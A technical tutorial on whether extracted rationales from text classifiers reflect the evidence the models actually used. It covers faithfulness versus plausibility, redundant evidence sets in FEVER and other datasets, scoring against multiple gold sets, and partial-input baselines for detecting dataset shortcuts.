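# When an extracted rationale is not the evidence the model used: spurious cues and multiple sufficient evidence sets

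## What an extracted rationale is and how it can differ from the evidence a model used

An extracted rationale is the part of an input text that a classifier reports as the reason for its label. The classifier gives each text one label from a fixed list, such as positive or negative for a film review. A label alone gives users little to check, so researchers have built systems that also return a sentence or phrase from the text. That excerpt can be a good reason for the label even if the model relied on other evidence, and readers can't tell from the excerpt alone whether the model used it.

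Fact checking shows the problem clearly because the label should rest on something in a document. The classifier receives a claim and a document, and returns SUPPORTS if the document shows the claim is true or REFUTES if it shows the claim is false. *FEVER* (Fact Extraction and VERification; Thorne, Vlachos and colleagues, 2018) introduced a dataset of 185,445 claims for this kind of task. Annotators wrote claims from sentences in the introductions of Wikipedia articles, then altered them, for instance by negating a claim or swapping one person for another. In a separate round, annotators who knew the article but not the source sentence judged whether each claim was supported, refuted or impossible to settle. For supported and refuted claims, they also recorded the sentences that justified their decision.

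*ERASER* (DeYoung, Jain and colleagues, 2019) later combined seven datasets with human-marked rationales into one benchmark, a shared set of tasks and scores. One of the seven is a simplified version of FEVER, which leaves out claims that annotators could not settle and claims whose support was spread over more than one document. About 110,000 claims remained, each with one of two labels and a single document averaging about twelve sentences.

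One of them, "Joan Crawford has had four marriages", appears as an example in *Why do you think that?* (Glockner, Habernal and Gurevych, 2020). Its label is SUPPORTS. One sentence of the document, the count sentence, states that Crawford married four times. The next, the divorce sentence, reports that her first three marriages ended in divorce and the last with the death of her husband, Alfred Steele. A reader who had only the divorce sentence could add three and one to get four. The neighbouring sentences cover other topics, such as Crawford's withdrawal from public life until her death in 1977 and her bad relations with her two older children.

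Each of the two marriage sentences is an evidence set, meaning a group of sentences (here a group of one) that together are enough to justify the label. Since either set is enough without the other, the document contains redundant evidence. Suppose human annotators marked the count sentence as the part of the input that justifies the label, which makes it the gold rationale. A classifier may return the same sentence as its extracted rationale, and so match the gold rationale, without having used that sentence at all.

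### Two ways to obtain a rationale

The simplest approach, called post-hoc explanation, is to let a model label the full input and then work out which part of the input was responsible. Some post-hoc methods use gradients, which measure how much a small change in each word's numerical representation would shift the output. LIME, another common method, runs the model on many altered copies of the input and fits a simpler model to the outputs. *What made you do this?* (Carter, Mueller and colleagues, 2018) masks words one by one, each time choosing the word whose masking least reduces the model's confidence. It then restores words, starting with the last one masked, until the model makes its original decision again.

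Post-hoc methods are convenient because they work on an already trained model, in some cases one that the user can only query, and don't reduce its accuracy. But they don't limit which parts of the input the model can use. For the Crawford claim, the classifier processed both marriage sentences and all the surrounding text, and the explanation is an estimate of which part influenced the prediction.

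A select-then-predict model puts the choice of text before the label. In the design that Lei, Barzilay and Jaakkola (2016), in *Rationalizing Neural Predictions*, introduced, a selector marks each word for keeping or dropping, and a predictor assigns the label from the kept words only. Nobody shows the selector which words are right. Both parts learn together from the labels, by minimising a cost of this form:

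cost = (prediction from the kept words − true value)² + λ₁ × (number of words kept) + λ₂ × (number of switches between keeping and dropping)

The first term favours selections that are enough to predict the label. The other two, weighted by λ₁ and λ₂, favour short selections and unbroken phrases. No term constrains how the predictor gets from the selected words to the label, which causes problems later.

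Training an extractor and a classifier together is difficult, so Jain, Pinter and colleagues (2020), in *Learning to Faithfully Rationalize by Construction*, separated them. An ordinary classifier supplies importance scores, an extractor turns the highest scores into a snippet, and a new classifier trains on snippets alone. The snippet is faithful in the sense that the final classifier never receives the rest of the document and so cannot use it. Jain and colleagues acknowledge that this does not explain why the extractor chose that snippet or how the classifier used it. In fact checking, the classifier also receives the claim, which the guarantee does not cover.

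*Model Interpretability and Rationale Extraction by Input Mask Optimization* (2025) still separates models that learn to produce rationales from methods that compute them afterwards, though its own method is post hoc and is designed to produce rationales that also resemble human ones.

### Faithful and plausible

An explanation is faithful if it shows what the model based its decision on. It is plausible if people find it convincing, whether or not it is faithful. In *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems*, a 2020 paper on natural language processing (NLP), Jacovi and Goldberg argued for distinguishing the two because many papers conflated them or did not say which they meant.

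Suppose the classifier reached SUPPORTS from the divorce sentence. That sentence is then a faithful rationale, and a plausible one to anyone who does the arithmetic. The count sentence would be more plausible but unfaithful, because the classifier didn't use it. If the classifier had instead relied on a word in the sentence about Crawford's children, only that sentence would be a faithful rationale, and most readers would take it for a malfunction.

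Jacovi and Goldberg thought that a plausible but unfaithful explanation may be the worst case. In their example, a judge receives a prediction that a defendant will reoffend, along with an explanation, and mistakes the explanation for the model's reasoning. The judge would have been more wary of an absurd explanation.

They also doubted that any explanation could be perfectly faithful, since it approximates the model's reasoning and so loses information. They called for judging faithfulness by degree, so that an explanation could be faithful enough to be useful for a particular task or kind of input. How to measure the degree remains unsettled. A thesis, *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026), describes validating faithfulness as an open problem. Nobody can observe a model's decision process directly, so researchers rely on proxies, which rest on different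 assumptions and can give conflicting results.

### Sufficient and necessary

The most common proxies work by removing text. Let m(c, D) be the label a model gives to claim c with document D, and let S be some of the document's sentences. Then S is sufficient if it alone keeps the label unchanged, so that m(c, S) = m(c, D), and necessary if removing it changes the label, so that m(c, D without S) ≠ m(c, D).

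Suppose a model labels the Crawford claim as a careful reader would. The count sentence and the divorce sentence are each sufficient, because the model returns SUPPORTS from either one alone. Neither is necessary by itself, but the pair is, because the model loses that label when both are removed. The reverse holds when a claim can be verified only by combining two sentences. Thorne and colleagues give the example that the Rodney King riots took place in the most populous county in the USA. One sentence places the riots in Los Angeles County, and another, from a different article, gives that county's population rank. For a model that relies on the text, each sentence is necessary but not sufficient.

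A single score for a word's "importance" does not distinguish these two properties, so *Necessity and Sufficiency for Explaining Text Classifiers* (2022) measures them separately. Carter and colleagues designed their method to handle redundant evidence. It returns several non-overlapping groups of words and stops when the remaining text no longer produces the decision. Each group is sufficient for the decision, but would not be if any word were removed. For the Crawford claim, an ideal run would return two groups, one from each marriage sentence.

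Sufficiency in this sense depends on the particular model, whereas an evidence set is defined by what its sentences mean. A classifier might return SUPPORTS when given only the sentence about Crawford's children, even though that sentence doesn't justify the label. This is more likely in the two-label version of FEVER, because the model must choose SUPPORTS or REFUTES even for an empty document. If it already returns SUPPORTS for the empty document, a sentence can pass as sufficient while adding nothing. Carter and colleagues' method returns no rationale for such default decisions.

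Weinbauer, Stadler and colleagues (2026) define "sufficient" more strictly in *On the Limits of Sufficient Explanations*. They count a part of the input as sufficient only if every input that contains it gets the same label. "Great" is then not sufficient for a positive review, since "not great" contains it. "Crawford married four times" is not sufficient either, because another document might contain "it is a myth that Crawford married four times". The researchers call the weaker property, m(c, S) = m(c, D), deletion sufficiency. The whole document always has this property, and on some tasks the user learns nothing about the classifier from knowing that a text has it.

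A rationale that passes the weaker test still supports a modest claim. In *Aligning Faithful Interpretations with their Social Attribution*, Jacovi and Goldberg (2020) proposed a procedure called predict-select-verify. The model labels the full text, a selector picks a passage, and the model must then give the same label from the passage alone. They claim only that the passage supports the decision, not that it contains everything the model used to reach it. The count sentence could pass this check even though the divorce sentence had decided the label.

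### Four ways for the reported sentence to hide the real basis

In the mildest case, the model used another valid evidence set. For example, a classifier might reach SUPPORTS from the divorce sentence, while a post-hoc method reports the count sentence because its wording is closer to the claim. This error matters when someone acts on the report. An editor who changes "four" to "three" in the count sentence will expect the label to change, but it will not.

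A more serious case is a shortcut elsewhere in the document, a cue that correlates with the label in a dataset without justifying it. Suppose the people who wrote the training claims seldom invented falsehoods about the dead, so documents mentioning a death mostly came with the label SUPPORTS. A classifier could learn this and label the Crawford claim from the mention of her death in 1977, while the explanation shows the count sentence. The label would still be SUPPORTS if someone rewrote both marriage sentences so that Crawford married twice. *Weakly- and Semi-supervised Evidence Extraction* (Pruthi, Dhingra and colleagues, 2020) gives an example from film reviews, "A horror movie that lacks cohesion". The word "horror" predicts a negative label because horror films tend to get poorer ratings, but no expert would mark it as evidence that this film is bad.

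Select-then-predict models can have the same fault, because the selector reads the whole input. Jacovi and Goldberg imagine a reviewer who finds a film about the history of Iran interesting and is disappointed only that it is so short. The selector infers a negative label from the word "Iran" and passes the word "disappointed" to the predictor as a plausible rationale. The predictor does use "disappointed", but the selector has already determined the label.

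The shortcut may also be in the claim, so that the document doesn't affect the label. Take the claim "Joan Crawford never married" and a dataset in which most claims containing "never" are false. The classifier returns REFUTES because of "never". The extracted rationale is the sentence that counts her marriages, which clearly refutes the claim, but the classifier would have returned the same label for a blank page. Thorne and colleagues found in trials that most annotators struggled to negate a claim except by adding "not", so they made the annotation screen highlight the word to discourage trivial negations. Glockner and colleagues addressed the risk in the design of their model, which tries each sentence of the document separately with the claim. They added a candidate with no sentence so that a label reached from the claim alone could be detected.

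Finally, a selector can encode the label in its choice of text. Suppose it predicts the label from the whole document, then passes the predictor a sentence with a semicolon for SUPPORTS and one without for REFUTES, and the predictor learns to classify by the semicolon. For the Crawford claim, the selector passes on the divorce sentence, which happens to contain a semicolon. That sentence looks like good evidence to a reader, but the predictor would have given the same label to any sentence with a semicolon.

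Jacovi and Goldberg call this a Trojan explanation: the selected text carries the information, but not in the way the reader assumes. Pruthi and colleagues point out a simpler version, in which a selector that can pick single tokens signals the class by selecting a full stop for one and a comma for the other. *Adversarial Cooperative Rationalization* (2025) warns that spurious correlations can arise even in clean data, because trivial patterns that are independent of the label can become correlated with it when the selector chooses among them.

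### Why human annotation cannot settle the matter

If annotators had marked both marriage sentences, every Crawford rationale in these invented cases would agree with the gold rationale. That agreement would not show whether a rationale is faithful, because a gold rationale records what justifies the label, regardless of what the classifier did. DeYoung and colleagues, whose benchmark includes agreement scores, state that such scores assess plausibility and do not establish what the model relied on. Jacovi and Goldberg wanted human judgement kept out of faithfulness tests altogether. Anyone who could tell by inspection that an explanation was faithful would already understand the model and not need the explanation. Wrong predictions also need explaining, and for those, human annotations show only what the model should have done.

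A system can also be trained directly to agree with human rationales. Pruthi and colleagues trained an extractor on human-marked passages and gave it the label as an input, so it can extract evidence for either a positive or a negative label from the same film review. They presented this as a way for users to verify a label quickly, not as an explanation of the classifier. *LLMs Should Not Yet Be Credited with Decision Explanation* (2026) makes a similar distinction for large language models, arguing that a plausible rationale shows that a model can generate rationales, but not that it has explained its decision.

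Disagreement with human marking also doesn't prove a rationale wrong, because the marking is incomplete. Thorne and colleagues had expert annotators search the whole of Wikipedia, with no suggested time limit, for every sentence that could serve as evidence on 1% of the claims. The ordinary annotators had found about 72% of the evidence the experts found. For the claim that Akshay Kumar is an actor, an expert added 34 sentences, most of them film listings. *The Fact Extraction and VERification (FEVER) Shared Task* (2018) describes a competition whose organisers had to extend the test set with evidence that competing systems had retrieved and the original annotation lacked. DeYoung and colleagues list FEVER among the datasets whose marking is more or less complete by default. Glockner and colleagues state that it is not, and the experts' search supports them. A classifier that reports the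 divorce sentence when annotators marked only the count sentence gets no credit for a valid answer, unless the scoring accepts several gold rationales.

### The order of checks

Suppose a tester deletes the count sentence and the label stays SUPPORTS. The model may have switched to the divorce sentence, or it may have based the label on the date of Crawford's death or the wording of the claim. This deletion test cannot distinguish these possibilities, so a careful evaluator first checks whether the dataset's documents contain several evidence sets and whether shortcuts predict the label without the evidence. The usual tool for detecting shortcuts is a partial-input baseline, a classifier trained or run without the part of the input that the task should require, such as one given claims but no documents.

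Next, the judge tests the rationale itself by deleting and keeping sentences. For a select-then-predict model, the judge also uses an independent predictor, a classifier trained separately from the selector so that the two can't learn a private code. For a post-hoc method, the judge plants a cue in the data, makes sure the model uses it to decide, and checks whether the method reports it. When a rationale fails, developers can change the training so that the reported sentence does decide the label, but the new model then needs the same checks. The judge words any claim about the rationale last, because the wording depends on which checks the rationale has passed.

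## Checking whether a dataset contains several sufficient sets of evidence

The document about Joan Crawford contains two sets of evidence, each sufficient to prove its claim. An evaluator needs to know this before testing any rationale drawn from the document, and can check it in FEVER because the annotators stored evidence as a list of sets. A system has to find only one set, but it must find every sentence in that set. *The Fact Extraction and VERification (FEVER) Shared Task* describes each set as minimal, so every sentence in it is needed.

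Let the list of evidence sets be E₁, …, Eₙ. A selection of sentences S justifies the label if it contains at least one whole set (Eᵢ ⊆ S for some i). The evidence is redundant when n is 2 or more. The Crawford claim has two sets of one sentence each, so n = 2. The claim about the Rodney King riots has one set of two sentences, so n = 1.

Sets of evidence can overlap. *FEVEROUS* (Aly, Guo and colleagues, 2021) is a later dataset of 87,026 claims that annotators checked against both sentences and tables in Wikipedia. Each annotation could hold up to three sets, which could share some of their evidence. If every set shares one sentence, deleting it leaves them all insufficient, whereas removing the proof of the Crawford claim requires deleting two sentences. In FEVEROUS, a supported claim needs evidence for every part, but evidence against one part is enough to refute a claim. A claim with two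 false parts will therefore have at least two sets if Wikipedia contradicts both.

Researchers often merge a claim's evidence sets into one list of sentences, and then they can't tell whether missing sentences broke one set or all of them. Yao, Zhou and colleagues (2026) merged the sets for FEVER claims this way in *Evaluating Context Compaction on the Questions That Come Later*. They cut documents to a quarter of their sentences and asked a current model, gpt-6-luna, whether the remaining text supported each claim. Of the claims it had judged correctly from the full text, the model changed its answer on 45% when the cut had removed any of the annotated evidence, and on 1% when all of that evidence survived. Second sets probably explain some of the unchanged answers, because a claim's merged evidence counts as broken even if one of its two sets is intact. But 29% of the claims were false,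 and "not supported" was the right answer for those however much text was missing. Counting the claims that still had one complete set would have separated these explanations.

### How FEVER, MultiRC and Movies differ

Three datasets in the ERASER benchmark show how much the meaning of a "marked rationale" varies.

| | FEVER | MultiRC | Movies |
|---|---|---|---|
| Task | Check a claim against a document | Judge an answer to a question about a text | Label a film review positive or negative |
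| What annotators marked | Alternative sets, most of them single sentences | One set of two or more sentences per question | Phrases that point to the label |
| Average per example | About 1.5 sets | 1 set | 8.7 phrases |

The FEVER average comes from two counts. DeYoung and colleagues list 146,856 pieces of evidence for 97,957 training claims, and Glockner and colleagues found that a single sentence could settle 96,702 of those claims. Most of the extra pieces must then be alternatives. (Glockner and colleagues' own overview has 1.0 rationales per example for FEVER and 1.5 for MultiRC. The two figures seem to have changed places, since they also state that each MultiRC question has a single rationale.)

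In MultiRC, a reader usually has to combine sentences. One question asks what we are seeing when we see lightning, and the proposed answer is the discharge of electrons. The marked set consists of "Eventually the electrons are discharged" and "This is what we see as lightning", and neither sentence settles the matter alone. (Models can often guess the label from one sentence anyway, which is a matter for the check on shortcuts.)

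A text can contain more sufficient sets of evidence than the one annotators marked. Yao and colleagues show a MultiRC paragraph with a question asking whether Pushkin was a published author and recognised by the Russian literary scene. The annotators marked sentence 1, which mentions the poem he published at fifteen, and sentence 2, which mentions his recognition. Sentence 4 says that he published his first long poem in 1820, so sentences 2 and 4 would answer the question just as well. A system that chose those two would lose marks even though its evidence was valid.

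*Accountable and Explainable Methods for Complex Reasoning over Text* (2022) points out that human rationales in fact checking and question answering mark the information that a correct answer needs. The film reviews in Movies have no such core. Glockner and colleagues reproduce part of a negative review in which four sentences in a row praise the actors, their characters and a subplot before the fifth says that the film "ultimately fails". Readers weigh such remarks against each other, and a marked phrase adds weight to one side. The 8.7 phrases are therefore not independent proofs of the label, although many reviews would surely keep their label if one phrase were missing.

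### How many FEVER claims have more than one set

Thorne and colleagues do not report what share of claims have several sufficient sets of evidence, but their figures put it at about 15% or more. They report that 31.75% of claims have more than one evidence sentence and that 16.82% require several sentences together. The remaining claims have several evidence sentences but do not require combining them, so they must have alternative sets.

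Two later counts of the development set, the part of the data that researchers use for tuning, push the limit up slightly. Wang, Li and colleagues (2022), in *IMCI*, sorted its claims by the size of their sets:

- 56.87% had only single-sentence sets
- 3.78% had both a single-sentence set and a larger one
- 6.02% had only larger sets
- 33.33% had no evidence, because Wikipedia could not settle them

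Only the 3.78% certainly have two sets, since a claim in the largest group might have one evidence sentence or ten. *Answering while Summarizing* (2019) reports that 27.3% of the claims that Wikipedia can settle have more than one evidence sentence. About 9% of all claims that Wikipedia can settle have only sets of two or more sentences, which leaves roughly 18% with a single-sentence set and at least one other.

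Annotators marked redundant evidence for between a sixth and a fifth of checkable FEVER claims. The true share is probably higher, because ordinary annotators missed more than a quarter of the evidence that experts found. Some marked sets are also insufficient. Thorne and colleagues checked 227 examples themselves and found that 91.2% were correct. Most of the rest had the right label but not enough evidence for it.

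### Sufficient and complete annotation

Annotation is sufficient when the annotator marks enough evidence to justify the label and then stops. It is complete, or "comprehensive" in DeYoung and colleagues' term, when the annotator marks everything in the document that justifies the label. "Sufficient" here describes how far the annotator went, not whether a model keeps its label. Stopping early is natural because a second set of evidence doesn't change the label. Thorne and colleagues advised their annotators to spend no more than two or three minutes on a claim.

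Sufficient annotation is enough for some purposes. In *Where Do Fact-Checking Errors Arise?*, Pavlíček, Kotyrba and colleagues (2026) studied whether an automatic fact checker fails because it doesn't find the evidence or because it misuses it. They count the evidence as found if the text passed to the model includes one complete annotated set. In a test with small collections of annotated passages, a single search achieved this for 226 of 228 claims, so they could trace nearly all the remaining errors to later steps. It is harder to conclude that the search failed when the text lacks every annotated set, because the text may still contain a valid set that nobody marked. That becomes more likely when the system searches a large collection, such as the twenty million Wikipedia passages in their harder test.

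DeYoung and colleagues had parts of three datasets annotated again to mark all the evidence, and they report figures from both rounds for two of them. The original annotators marked 7.45% of the text in the Movies validation set, while the new annotation marked 19.10%. Evidence Inference, a dataset of questions about clinical trial reports, went from 1.3 pieces of evidence per question to 5.0. These are not exact before-and-after comparisons because the new annotation covered only some of the documents, but the gaps are large.

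The clearest deliberate comparison between marking enough evidence and marking all of it comes from hospital billing. Medical coders read a patient's records and assign codes for diagnoses and procedures, and software that suggests codes must show the text supporting each one. For *MDACE*, Cheng, Jafari and colleagues (2023) hired professional coders to mark that text. Cheng and colleagues explain that coders usually look for enough evidence to support a code and ignore equally good evidence they find later. They let the coders work this way on 302 inpatient charts and got 3,934 marked spans. On 52 charts coded for doctors' professional fees, they asked for all the evidence and got 5,563 spans.

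The professional-fee charts had about eight times as many spans per chart, but they also had more codes. They averaged about 3.4 spans per code, roughly three times the other group's 1.2. Part of this difference may not come from thoroughness, because different teams coded the two groups under different rules, and the professional-fee team used more of each patient's notes.

Low agreement between annotators on rationales can be a sign of redundant evidence, so an evaluator should look at the disagreements before blaming the annotators. Before the main work, two coders on each team independently marked the same three charts. Their Krippendorff's alpha, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is what chance would produce, was 0.53 for inpatient charts and only 0.24 for professional fees. After discussion, it rose to 0.97 and 0.96. The initial scores were low partly because coders had marked the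 same or similar evidence in different places, which Cheng and colleagues argue should count as agreement.

Cheng and colleagues also tried scoring that ignores position, so that a phrase counts as correct wherever it occurs in the chart. On inpatient charts, their model's precision on exact spans (the share of its reported spans that were correct) rose from 18.0% to 34.0%, because many of its apparent errors had been repetitions of the right phrase. On the completely annotated charts, precision changed little, from 21.9% to 21.1%. This scoring can wrongly accept "hr" as heart rate where it means hour, and it misses a second proof in different words, such as Crawford's divorces.

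Even the "complete" annotation probably misses some evidence. Cheng and colleagues warn that because each patient has so many notes, their coders may have marked most of the evidence, but not all of it.

### Why equally accurate models settle on different evidence

Ordinary training rewards a classifier for the right label, whichever evidence it uses. Suppose a very simple model adds up two signals:

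score = w₁x₁ + w₂x₂

Here x₁ is 1 if the document states the number of marriages, x₂ is 1 if it lists how each marriage ended, and a high score means SUPPORTS. If the two always occur together in the training documents, only the sum w₁ + w₂ matters. A model with weights (4, 0) relies on the count, one with (0, 4) relies on the list, and one with (2, 2) relies on both, but all three give identical labels and so have the same accuracy. Which one training produces depends on accidents such as the random starting weights. Their scores would differ if an editor changed one of the sentences.

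Many different models can fit the same data about equally well, which Leo Breiman discussed in 2001 as the Rashomon effect. Real evidence rarely occurs in perfect pairs, but a model that already labels a document correctly from one passage gains little by learning to use another.

Glockner and colleagues saw something similar in their sentence-selecting models. They trained one version with the gold sentences and another without. The two best versions gave the same label to 93.8% of FEVER claims but chose the same sentence in only 86% of those cases, so they agreed on the label and differed on the sentence for roughly 13% of all claims. Because each version labels from its chosen sentence alone, an unreliable explanation method can't be the cause. The difference in training may partly explain the different choices, though, and some of the chosen sentences were not valid evidence.

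Beckh and Rüping (2025), in *When Sufficient is not Enough*, reasoned that if models pick up different parts of the evidence, their pooled rationales should come closer to the complete set. They used twenty medical coding models with the same architecture. Ten had learned from labels alone, with a penalty that discouraged attention to irrelevant words, and ten had also learned from human-marked evidence. Within each group, the models differed only in their random starting points. The researchers used a post-hoc method to score each word's importance for a code, then pooled all the words above a threshold.

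They tested the result on fully annotated MDACE records. Recall is the share of human-marked words that the models reported, and precision is the share of reported words that humans had marked.

| | Recall, labels only | Precision, labels only | Recall, with marked evidence | Precision, with marked evidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Best single model | 0.60 | 0.65 | 0.62 | 0.79 |
| Highest score by any one model on each case | 0.81 | 0.92 | 0.80 | 0.94 |
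| Ten models pooled | 0.87 | 0.49 | 0.86 | 0.57 |

Pooling raised recall from about 0.60 to about 0.86 but lowered precision substantially. The gain looks smaller next to the middle row, which shows that on a typical case one of the ten models found nearly as much as all of them together, though nobody could have known in advance which one. Pooling also can never lower recall, even if the added words are random. A stricter test would compare the pool with a single model whose threshold had been lowered until it reported as many words.

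The test was also small. Only 44 cases had both sufficient and complete annotations for the same codes, and 17 of those had more than one span. If one of those 17 went from complete failure to complete success, the average would shift by 0.06, which is as large as the gap between the last two rows. The study is good evidence that one model's rationale can miss much of the valid evidence, but it is too small to give a precise estimate of the gain from pooling.

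It also shows that the pool can miss evidence. For one code, humans had marked "glomus vagale tumor". Nearly all the models selected related words or fragments, but none selected "tumor", probably because the word occurs with too many other codes to help tell them apart. Ten models that differ only in their starting point share such omissions, and combining the two groups brought no further benefit. In several other cases, the pool contained valid evidence that the annotators had missed, so part of the measured loss in precision came from incomplete annotations.

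### Scoring a rationale when there are two gold sets

Redundant evidence forces a choice about how to score. Call the count sentence R1 and the divorce sentence R2. The usual score is F1, which combines precision and recall:

F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall)

Suppose a system reports R2. If the annotators marked only R1, it scores 0. If the evaluator merges both sets into one, precision is 1 because R2 is correct, but recall is ½ because R1 is missing, so F1 is 0.67. Glockner and colleagues instead compare each selection with the gold set it matches best, which gives R2 a score of 1.

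| System reports | F1 against R1 alone | F1 against the union | F1 against the closest set |
|---|---|---|---|
| R1 | 1 | 0.67 | 1 |
| R2 | 0 | 0.67 | 1 |
| R1 and R2 | 0.67 | 1 | 0.67 |
| Neither, but another sentence | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The closest-set score suits a system that should give one good reason, and the union suits one that should find all of them, as in billing or legal compliance. Using the union for a system meant to return one sentence penalises it for omitting the other evidence. Scoring against R1 alone is hard to defend once R2 is known, but evaluators do it unknowingly whenever the annotation is incomplete.

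FEVER's competition used a more lenient rule. An answer earned a point if the label was correct and the returned sentences included one complete set of evidence. Extra sentences were not penalized, and the third-place team returned so many that fewer than a quarter of its sentences were marked as evidence. Such a score shows that the system returned a complete set, but not which sentence its label depended on.

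These scores do not test faithfulness, whichever gold set is used. A model that labels the Crawford claim using R2 but reports R1 gets a perfect 1 under the closest-set score, the same as a model that used R1.

### Estimating redundancy in a new dataset

Few datasets are completely annotated, but an evaluator can estimate redundancy from a random sample of perhaps a few hundred inputs. Annotators should try to find every set of sentences that justifies the label, and record each set separately instead of highlighting sentences. For each set, they should check whether it would justify the label alone and whether it still would with any sentence removed. The cost depends mostly on the length of the text. DeYoung and colleagues' annotators needed about five minutes for a film review and 31 minutes for a clinical trial article, at about $13 per article.

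Two people should annotate each input separately, because coders in Cheng and colleagues' study often missed evidence that they accepted after another coder found it. The overlap between the two annotators' results also gives a rough estimate of how many sets both missed. If one annotator finds 40 sets, the other finds 36, and 30 are the same, the estimated total is 40 × 36 / 30 = 48, of which they have found 46. This assumes that they search independently and that all sets are equally easy to find. Both will tend to find the obvious sets, so the true total is likely to be higher.

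The evaluator then runs several models on the sample and pools the passages they extract. Beckh and Rüping, whose models differed only in their random start, suggest using more diverse models, and the shared failure on "tumor" supports that advice. People still have to decide which of the pooled passages justify the label, because models also extract spurious cues and punctuation.

Checking for several sufficient sets mostly means examining passages that the original annotation counts as wrong. After the FEVER competition, its organisers had volunteers examine evidence that the competing systems had returned for 618 claims but that the scoring had rejected or the annotation lacked. The volunteers found 308 new valid sets for claims already labelled as supported or refuted, and 280 of these sets were single sentences. The new evidence also settled 87 claims that had been labelled as impossible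 to settle, and three claims had the wrong label.

Those figures don't give a rate for FEVER as a whole, because the organisers favoured claims that many systems had got wrong. An evaluator who wants a rate should judge the rejected passages for every input in the random sample. Mixing in some accepted passages and random sentences, without telling the annotators which are which, also helps keep them from approving whatever a model has found.

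The evaluator should report the share of inputs with at least two sufficient sets of evidence, the share whose sets have no sentence in common, and the share of rejected passages that turned out to be valid. The evaluator should also keep the list of sets for each input, so that a deletion test can remove every known set instead of only the one the system reported.

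## Checking whether shortcuts predict the label without the evidence

After a tester removes every known evidence set, a classifier may still use a shortcut to predict the right label. Partial-input baselines can reveal such shortcuts in a dataset before anyone tests a particular model.

Feng, Wallace and Boyd-Graber (2019), in *Misleading Failures of Partial-input Baselines*, break the procedure into four steps:

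1. Choose which part of the input to keep.
2. Cut every training and test example down to that part.
3. Train a new classifier from scratch on the shortened training examples.
4. Measure its accuracy on the shortened test examples.

The evaluator then compares this accuracy with the majority rate, which is the accuracy of always giving the most common label. About half the claims in the two-label version of FEVER are true, so a claim-only classifier that scores 50% does no better than always giving the same label. In fact checking, an evaluator can cut the input in three different ways.

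| Part removed | What the classifier still receives | Possible reasons for a score above the majority rate |
|---|---|---|
| Document | The claim | Telltale wording, or facts the model already knows |
| Claim | The document | Topics or phrases that tend to come with one label |
| Gold rationale | The claim and the rest of the document | Any of the above, or valid evidence that nobody marked |

Removing the gold rationale gives the least clear result. If annotators had marked only the count sentence, a classifier could still legitimately predict SUPPORTS from the divorce sentence. The evaluator should remove every known evidence set and compare the classifier's score with the claim-only baseline's, because the classifier still sees the claim.

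Running an existing model on shortened inputs gives results that are hard to interpret, as Elazar, Paranjape and colleagues (2023) explain in *Measuring and Improving Attentiveness to Partial Inputs with Counterfactuals*. The model has never seen inputs with a part missing, so its answer may only be a reaction to an unfamiliar kind of text. Training a new classifier on the shortened inputs avoids that problem, but its score then reflects the dataset rather than the original model.

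### Claims that give away their labels

The best-known early results come from natural language inference, a task close to fact checking. Given two sentences, a premise and a hypothesis, a model decides whether the premise shows the hypothesis to be true (entailment), false (contradiction) or neither (neutral). For SNLI, a large dataset from 2015, crowd workers read an image caption and wrote one hypothesis for each label. In *Annotation Artifacts in Natural Language Inference Data*, Gururangan, Swayamdipta and colleagues (2018) trained a simple text classifier on the hypotheses alone. It labelled 67.0% of the test hypotheses correctly, compared with 34.3% for always choosing the most common label. On the two test sets of MultiNLI, a dataset with more varied premises, it scored 53.9% and 52.3%, compared with about 35% for the same baseline.

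The crowd workers' habits explain much of this. They often contradicted a caption by negating something or writing that someone was sleeping. They wrote neutral hypotheses by adding a purpose or an adjective, and entailed ones by replacing "dog" with "animal" or leaving words out. The instructions may have encouraged some of these habits, because their worked example described two dogs as "animals outdoors" and had some puppies running "to catch a stick". Length was also a cue, since half of the hypotheses with twelve or more words were neutral.

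Newer work still finds such cues. *Product-of-Experts Training Reduces Dataset Artifacts in Natural Language Inference* (2026) lists "not", "nobody", "no" and "never" as the words a hypothesis-only model most associates with contradiction. Hypotheses written by language models contain cues too. *Hypothesis-only Biases in Large Language Model-Elicited Natural Language Inference* (2024) reports high hypothesis-only accuracy on such data. Classifiers trained on it did better on other models' hypotheses than on human ones, which suggests that the models produce similar cues.

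FEVER has the same weakness, since annotators made many of its false claims by altering true ones. In *Towards Debiasing Fact Verification Models*, Schuster, Shah and colleagues (2019) trained the language model BERT on the claims alone. It labeled 61.7% of claims correctly, while always choosing the most common of the three labels would have scored 33.3%. The leading system from the FEVER competition, which also used the evidence, was only about eight points better.

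To find the phrases responsible, Schuster and colleagues ranked pairs of words by local mutual information:

LMI(w, l) = p(w, l) × log( p(l | w) / p(l) )

Here w is the phrase and l is the label. The logarithm is large when the phrase makes the label much more likely, and the factor p(w, l) keeps very rare phrases from ranking at the top. "Did not" ranked first for REFUTES. Refuted claims contained 83% of its occurrences in the training set and 90% in the development set. "Yet to", "refused to" and "failed to" were similar.

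A claim-only classifier might also rely on facts learned in pretraining, since BERT was trained on Wikipedia. Schuster and colleagues checked this with an older model, which scored 57.3% when trained with word representations learned from other text and 54.1% with random ones, so prior knowledge explained little of that model's success. BERT encoded more facts, and the comparison doesn't show how much of its score came from them.

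Guessing the label is easier in the two-label version of FEVER, which leaves out claims that could not be settled from Wikipedia. *Elastic weight consolidation for better bias inoculation* (2020) reports that on this version RoBERTa, a more thoroughly trained successor to BERT, scored 79.09% from the claim alone and 92.24% with the evidence. Anyone using the 92% to judge how well the model uses evidence should therefore compare it with the 79% it scored without any.

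### A test set in which the claim cannot help

Schuster and colleagues also built a test set in which claim wording is useless. They started with a claim and its evidence, then wrote a second pair that had the same label but stated a contrary fact. Crossing the two pairs gives two more with the opposite label. One of their examples concerns the actor Tim Roth:

| | Evidence says he is English | Evidence says he is American |
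|---|---|---|
| **Claim: he is an English actor** | SUPPORTS (original) | REFUTES |
| **Claim: he is an American actor** | REFUTES | SUPPORTS |

Every claim now occurs once with each label, and so does every piece of evidence. The researchers expanded the original 239 pairs to 956. Two people relabelled 285 of these and agreed with the intended labels 94% of the time.

BERT's accuracy fell from 86.2% on ordinary supported and refuted FEVER claims to 58.3% on the newly created pairs, and the competition's leading system fell from 81.8% to 58.7%. The leading system's score should be compared with 33%, which it would have scored using only the claim, rather than with guessing. The researchers had picked original pairs that it labelled correctly, so if it had ignored the evidence, it would have repeated its answer for the original claim when the evidence changed, and been wrong. It would also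 have given the rewritten claim the same label with both pieces of evidence, and been right once, for a total of one correct answer in the three new pairs. A score of 58.7% means that the evidence affected many of its labels, though far fewer than it should have.

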